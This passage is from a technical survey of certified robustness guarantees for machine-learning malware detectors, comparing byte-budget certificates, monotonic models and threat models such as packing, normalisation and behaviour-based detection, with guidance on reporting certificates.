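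Incer and colleagues' detector has a better chance against packing. It combines the imports listed in the file with those a sandbox records the program loading, so an import hidden by packing can still count when the program runs. Packing can also raise its packer feature from 0 to 1. But malware that detects the sandbox and stays inactive can lower many features at once, and switching from a known packer to one the tools do not recognise would reset the packer feature to 0.

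*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* extends this approach to classifying the log of what a program does as it runs. New log entries can raise the malice score but not lower it. Packing therefore does not help the attacker if the program, once unpacked, still produces all its original entries, but the guarantee does not apply if the malware hides or replaces some of its actions.

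The guarantee covers rewriting a program only if every feature the detector uses stays the same or increases. ERDALT is not in the table because its training examples and EMBER features do not meet the conditions of its proof.

| Guarantee | Appended content | Added sections | Removed content | Moved content | Packing | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic trees, Incer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only a removed signature | Yes, if imports and behaviour stay the same | Only if no recorded feature disappears | Only if the same imports and actions remain |
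| Non-negative MalConv with a sigmoid output | Yes, if padding has no influence | Not strictly, because header bytes change | No | No | No | No |
| Non-negative Mal2GCN | Yes | Yes, if they add no functions | No | Yes, if the function graph stays the same | No | Only for calls and strings added inside existing functions |
| Monotonic models with 40 features, Gimenez and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only a removed signature | Only if no feature falls | No | No |
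| MalSets, for Android apps | Yes | Yes, for added code | No | Yes, if the extracted strings stay the same | No | No |
| Monotonic models on execution logs | Yes | Yes | Only if every earlier log entry remains | Yes, if behaviour stays the same | Only if every earlier log entry remains | Only if every earlier log entry remains |

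## Threat models that would make a certificate meaningful

Byte budgets and monotonic guarantees use different definitions of N(x), the set of files over which a verdict must stay the same. For a malicious file, N(x) should ideally contain every harmful file that an attacker could feasibly make from it. It should exclude benign programs, because the detector would have to flag any that were included. Nobody can specify this set exactly, so every practical threat model uses a simpler one. The choice of set determines which attacks the proof covers and how many false alarms result.

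### The case for and against edit distance

Edit distance can describe any attack, because some number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions can reproduce any change to a file. Huang and colleagues also allow the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the detector, so their proof doesn't rely on keeping the detector secret. Their argument for using distance to measure an attacker's effort applies to attacks that repeat small edits, where a longer attack changes more bytes.

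The finding that 83% of sampled YARA rule matches depend on fewer than 128 bytes doesn't show how much of a file attackers change. An attacker may need to alter only one byte to break a match. Repacking a 250,000-byte program can break the same rules and may be no more work for the attacker, though the edit is about two thousand times larger than 128 bytes.

The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when one easy step can change megabytes. A certificate that covers changes of up to r bytes stops every attacker limited to effort C only if no edit within that effort changes more than r bytes. Packing and zero-padding both violate this condition by a wide margin. Gimenez and colleagues describe a case in which the larger edit is also the easier one. Off-the-shelf tools can add whole sections to a program automatically, but removing an imported function generally requires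 the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. A packer can hide imports without the source code, but packing is also a very large edit.

Huang and colleagues present their byte limit as a step towards realistic threat models. The limit suits an attacker who patches a few bytes to escape a known rule. For other attackers, the number of bytes changed is a poor guide to whether they could make the edit.

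### Packed files and the limits of static detection

A wider set runs into a limit that better proofs cannot remove. Suppose a packer turns malicious and benign programs into files that no practical static detector can tell apart. Let d be the share of packed malware that a detector flags and a the share of packed benign programs that it flags. If the files look alike, the two shares can differ only by some small amount ε, so

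a ≥ d − ε.

A detector that never misses malware packed this way (d = 1) must also flag almost every benign program packed the same way.

If a share q of benign programs use such a packer, a detector with this guarantee has an overall false-alarm rate of at least q(1 − ε). Huang and colleagues note that developers typically keep false alarms below a limit between 0.1% and 1%. With a limit of 0.5%, a detector can provide the guarantee only if no more than about one benign program in 200 uses a packer of this kind.

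Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that comes close to meeting the premise. Once they removed clues such as file size, their classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence about the classifiers they trained and doesn't prove that every static detector would fail. A packed program has to contain its decryption key or obtain it when it runs. If the key is in the file, a static tool could in principle find it and decrypt the program.

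*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) showed how a program could hide fixed values, such as addresses, using opaque constants. These are pieces of code that always produce the same value but make it hard to determine that value without running them. Replacing fixed addresses with opaque constants obscured the order in which a program's instructions run and the places where it stores data. In the strongest version, finding the value exactly means solving a 3SAT problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. 3SAT is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case quickly.

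Moser and colleagues applied the technique to three worms. A research detector that looked for malicious sequences of operations recognised all three originals but none of the altered versions. Two of four commercial scanners also missed all three altered versions, and the other two missed one each. Those two still recognised some worms by bytes in the data section, which the technique had left unencrypted.

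In a test on Linux programs, the simpler version of the technique increased code size by 237% on average, so a program with 100,000 bytes of code would end up at least 237,000 bytes from the original in edit distance. The altered programs ran about 50% slower on demanding tasks, but this matters little to an attacker using someone else's computer.

Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, question the 3SAT argument because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a randomly chosen formula may be easy. They therefore chose formulas with six clauses per variable, for which a standard method of proof needs exponentially many steps to show that no solution exists. They then defeated their own construction by using the fact that random formulas with that many clauses almost never have a solution. An analyser can recognise the pattern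 and assume there is no solution without proving it. If a program's other formulas are also random, this shortcut wrongly removes a real condition fewer than six times in a million.

The hardness result therefore limits tools that must be exactly right, but malware detectors already tolerate some errors. Sheridan and Sherr suspect that similar shortcuts would defeat other kinds of opaque constants, but they have not proved it.

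A defender can also answer the packing argument by running the file until it unpacks. Moser and colleagues recommend dynamic analysis because most of these obfuscations stop working once the code runs. The unpacked program may differ clearly from a benign one, so the detector no longer has to treat both alike. However, the guarantee then depends on successful unpacking, and malware can be written not to unpack when it detects a test environment.

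A detector can also flag every file made with a recognisable packer, with few false positives if only malware uses that packer. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study of three million software downloads in 2014, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones used known packers. Some packers appeared only in malware, but more than half of the 69 packers appeared in both groups. An attacker can switch to one of the shared packers or write a new one.

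An organisation can also block all unknown packers. This still causes false alarms, which may be acceptable on a server that runs a short list of approved programs but are harder to justify on home computers. Some commercial products already come close to this policy. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a clean copy of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer that legitimate companies use, and more than ten products on VirusTotal flagged 564 of them.

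### Why certifying benign files can do harm

As with infected host programs and PDFs, a certificate for a benign file also protects any malicious implant within its radius from detection. RS-Del's median radius of 137 bytes covers both benign and malicious files, and some harmful changes are that small. For example, replacing the web address from which a program downloads updates may take only a few dozen bytes.

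Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in text classification. Changing one word can turn "likes" into "loves" or "hates", so a guarantee that covers every one-word change forces the classifier to misclassify at least one of the new sentences. They don't apply this to infected programs or reverse mimicry, where the attacker benefits directly from a stable benign verdict.

A large certified radius for a benign host also limits the radius its infected copy can have. If the two files are d edits apart and the detector classifies both correctly, their certified neighbourhoods cannot overlap, because a file in both would need two different verdicts. The two radii therefore add up to at most d − 1. If an implant changes 100 bytes and the host has a radius of 80, the infected copy can have a radius of at most 19.

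RS-Del lets a defender lower the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict, which enlarges the certified radius for malicious files and shrinks it for benign ones. For benign programs the defender already knows, a cryptographic hash is safer than any certified radius because it matches only the exact file, not altered copies.

### Alternatives to a byte budget

The table states five alternatives formally. M is a list of transformations, cost(x, x′) is the least an attacker must spend to turn x into x′, n(x) is the file after cleaning or unpacking, and b(x) is a log of what the program does when run. The distance function dist counts edits.

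| Threat model | Guarantee | An edit it covers | An edit it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-preserving transformations | Same verdict for every file that a sequence of transformations in M can make from x | Swapping two functions, if M includes this | Packing, if M leaves it out |
| Attacker cost | Same verdict for every x′ with cost(x, x′) ≤ C | Automatic padding, if it costs less than C | A rewrite that costs more than C |
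| Normalisation before classification | Same verdict for every x′ with dist(n(x), n(x′)) ≤ r | Zeros added at the end, if n removes them | Packing that n cannot undo |
| Observed behaviour | Same verdict for every x′ with dist(b(x), b(x′)) ≤ r | Packing, if the program still acts normally in the test | Staying inactive during the test |
| Malware only | If f(x) is malicious, f(x′) is malicious for every x′ in N(x) | 500 MB of appended content, if N(x) allows any addition | An implant in a benign program |

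*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail what a threat model has to specify: the transformations available to the attacker, the behaviour that must survive them, whether the result has to look plausible to a person, and which automatic clean-up steps the attack has to withstand. For example, an attack that adds unused permissions to an Android app fails if the defender removes unused permissions before classification.

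No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues define sameness by a set of tests. Tests work for checking an attack, but a certificate has to cover files that nobody has made or tested. N(x) is easier to define by a list of transformations, even if some of them occasionally break the program.

One of their theorems also suggests a method of proof. Every list of transformations limits how a file's features can change. An attack on real programs can succeed only if some feature change within those limits fools the classifier. If a defender proves that no such change exists, no listed transformation can evade detection. The PDF certificates of Chen and colleagues follow this pattern, and the permitted changes to the document tree set the limits.

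The limits are hard to set correctly because adding one function call to a program may also require valid inputs and extra libraries, which change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and warn that an attacker usually cannot predict their effect. A defender has the same problem, and a proof that leaves out side effects may not cover files that an attacker can make.

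In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues proved an early guarantee of this kind. They call a detector complete for a disguise if it catches all malware that uses the disguise, and sound if it never raises a false alarm. They proved that an existing detector, which compares what programs do instead of their exact instructions, is complete for several common disguises. The proof doesn't limit how many bytes can change, but it assumes that tools for tasks such as mapping the program's possible paths work perfectly. Opaque constants can make this assumption fail. When Moser and colleagues used them to hide jump addresses, a commercial disassembler made so many errors that the research detector could no longer identify the library calls it needed.

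A certificate could guarantee that evading the detector takes at least a given amount of money or working time. Defenders want to know this, but it is difficult to prove. They would need a lower bound on the money or time required for every possible attack, including attacks that use tools nobody has written yet. The bound would also change with prices. Gimenez and colleagues say their own guarantee holds only if defenders keep their assessment of attackers' abilities up to date.

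In tests, evading a detector often takes little effort. Pierazzi and colleagues added code from benign Android apps to malicious ones, using a dataset of 170,000 apps. Making an app that evaded a leading detector, or a version of that detector strengthened against such attacks, took minutes on average. The test gives an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs, whereas a certificate would need a lower bound.

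Queries to the detector are easier to count, and a formal guarantee could limit an attacker's chance of success to at most δ when the attacker makes at most k queries. This would cover an attacker who searches by trial and error and runs out of queries. It would not cover one who searches offline against a similar detector and submits only the finished file, as in the transferred attacks on RS-Del. The attack tests on malware and PDF detectors measure queries and computing time but do not prove a bound of this kind. Any limit on attacker effort high enough to include an ordinary packer also brings back the problem of false alarms on packed files.

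Normalising a file, or cleaning it before classification, can undo even a huge edit. If Emotet's padding had consisted only of zeros at the end of the file, removing them would have restored the original. A detector would then give the padded and original files the same verdict, even if its certified radius were zero. An attacker could respond with random padding, which is harder to remove because some legitimate programs keep data after the last section.

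Unpacking extends the idea to packed files. Repacking a program with a new key no longer matters if the unpacker recovers the same code each time. A byte certificate on the unpacked program could cover any small differences that remain, such as changed addresses. But Huang and colleagues point out that normalisation cannot fully undo the displaced-code attack, because resolving the conditions it hides is NP-hard. A heuristic may resolve many cases, but the guarantee covers only the files on which it works.

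A detector needs a rule for files that it cannot normalise. If it classifies them as benign, attackers will try to make normalisation fail. If it blocks them, it will raise false alarms on legitimate software with unusual protection. Sending them for further analysis avoids both errors but leaves those files without an automatic guarantee.

A guarantee over a program's observed behaviour does not depend on how the file stores its code, so packing and recompilation may leave the detector's input unchanged. Huang and colleagues suggest applying deletion smoothing to sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, but leave this to future work. Deleting entries from the recorded log would avoid having to run a program with missing bytes. Gimenez and colleagues cite an existing certification scheme for dynamic detectors, but note that it too covers only small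 changes.

A limit on inserted system calls would have the same weakness as a limit on inserted bytes, because a program can make thousands of harmless calls in a loop. A monotonic model of the system-call log would tolerate any number of additions, but not missing actions.

Recording actions is also harder when the program is hostile. Taint tracking, for example, marks sensitive data and follows where a program sends it. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar write in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* that the method is quite robust at catching attacks on benign software but has many difficulties with software that may itself be malicious. A proof about the recorded log does not cover actions that a program hides from the recorder or delays until after the test.

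A one-sided guarantee, which covers only malware, can be added to any of the other threat models and avoids certifying infected copies of benign programs as benign. False alarms remain a problem, because the detector has to flag any benign program that an allowed transformation can produce from detected malware. If the attacker may delete anything, for example, the detector has to flag even an empty file.

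The most useful certificate would probably come from a detector that unpacks the file first and then guarantees only that a malicious verdict will survive a published list of transformations. Appending content, adding sections and repacking with a supported packer are good candidates for the list because they are easy to make and automate. Parts of such a system already exist, including monotonic classifiers and automatic unpackers, but there is no proof that covers the whole process, including the programs that read headers and unpack code.

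### How to report a certificate

A certified radius or accuracy is hard to interpret without the conditions it depends on. The table reports more of these conditions for the RS-Del results on Sleipnir2 at a deletion probability of 99.5%.

| What to report | RS-Del on Sleipnir2 |
|---|---|
| Budget in bytes | Median of 137 |
| Budget as a share of the file | Median of 0.06%, ranging from 0% to 9% |
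| Permitted edits | Any insertions, deletions and substitutions |
| Verdicts protected | Malicious and benign |
| Accuracy on unaltered files | 96.5% overall, with 0.5% false alarms |
| Conditions | Each certificate holds with 95% confidence |
| Observed evasive variants inside the certified set | Not measured |

A threat model should state the edit budget both in bytes and as a share of the file, because the same number of bytes can be most of a tiny file and almost none of a large one. For chunk voting, it should also specify how many separate blocks the edits may include. An evaluation of a detector that unpacks files should report how often unpacking fails and what happens to those files. It should separate the results for malicious and benign files, since a large radius is desirable only for malware.

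The last row would connect the proof to attacks in use. Researchers would collect pairs of files, each consisting of an original malicious program and a later variant that evaded some ordinary detector. The measure is

coverage = variants inside the certified set of a correctly detected original / all variants in the sample.

The variants must have evaded a detector other than the certified one. A variant that evades the certified detector cannot lie inside a valid certificate for a malicious verdict, so coverage measured on such variants would always be zero, apart from sampling errors.

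The ten variants below are invented to show the calculation. The byte certificate comes from a smoothed detector whose certified radius differs for each original. The other guarantee comes from a monotonic detector that flags all ten originals, and it holds for any amount of appended content.

| Invented variant | Edit distance in bytes | Smoothed detector's verdict on the original, with radius | Inside the byte certificate | Inside the append guarantee |
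|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte changed | 1 | Malicious, 137 | Yes | No |
| Header fields changed | 40 | Malicious, 110 | Yes | No |
| More header fields changed | 60 | Malicious, 45 | No | No |
| Short strings replaced | 90 | Benign, 120 | No | No |
| Text appended | 8,000 | Malicious, 137 | No | Yes |
| More text appended | 60,000 | Malicious, 130 | No | Yes |
| Zeros appended | 500,000,000 | Malicious, 125 | No | Yes |
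| Program packed | 240,000 | Malicious, 137 | No | No |
| Packed program given a new key | 230,000 | Malicious, 90 | No | No |
| Program recompiled | 150,000 | Malicious, 100 | No | No |

The byte certificate covers two of the ten variants, and the append guarantee covers three. The fourth variant is within the original's certified radius but does not count, because the certified verdict is wrong. If a defender flags a file whenever either detector does, the two guarantees together cover five variants. But neither guarantee would cover a variant with both a changed header and appended text, and the combined detector would raise at least as many false alarms as either one alone.

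A real study would need many more files. With two successes out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 56%, even if the sample is random. Some variants would also have no known original. If five such files were added to this sample, the byte certificate's coverage could be anywhere from 2 out of 15 (13%) to 7 out of 15 (47%), and the study should report that range.

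The choice of variants can also change the result. One campaign may produce thousands of nearly identical files, so researchers should report coverage by campaign as well as by file. They should also repeat the measurement after a detector goes into use, because attackers who learn which edits it covers can switch to others.
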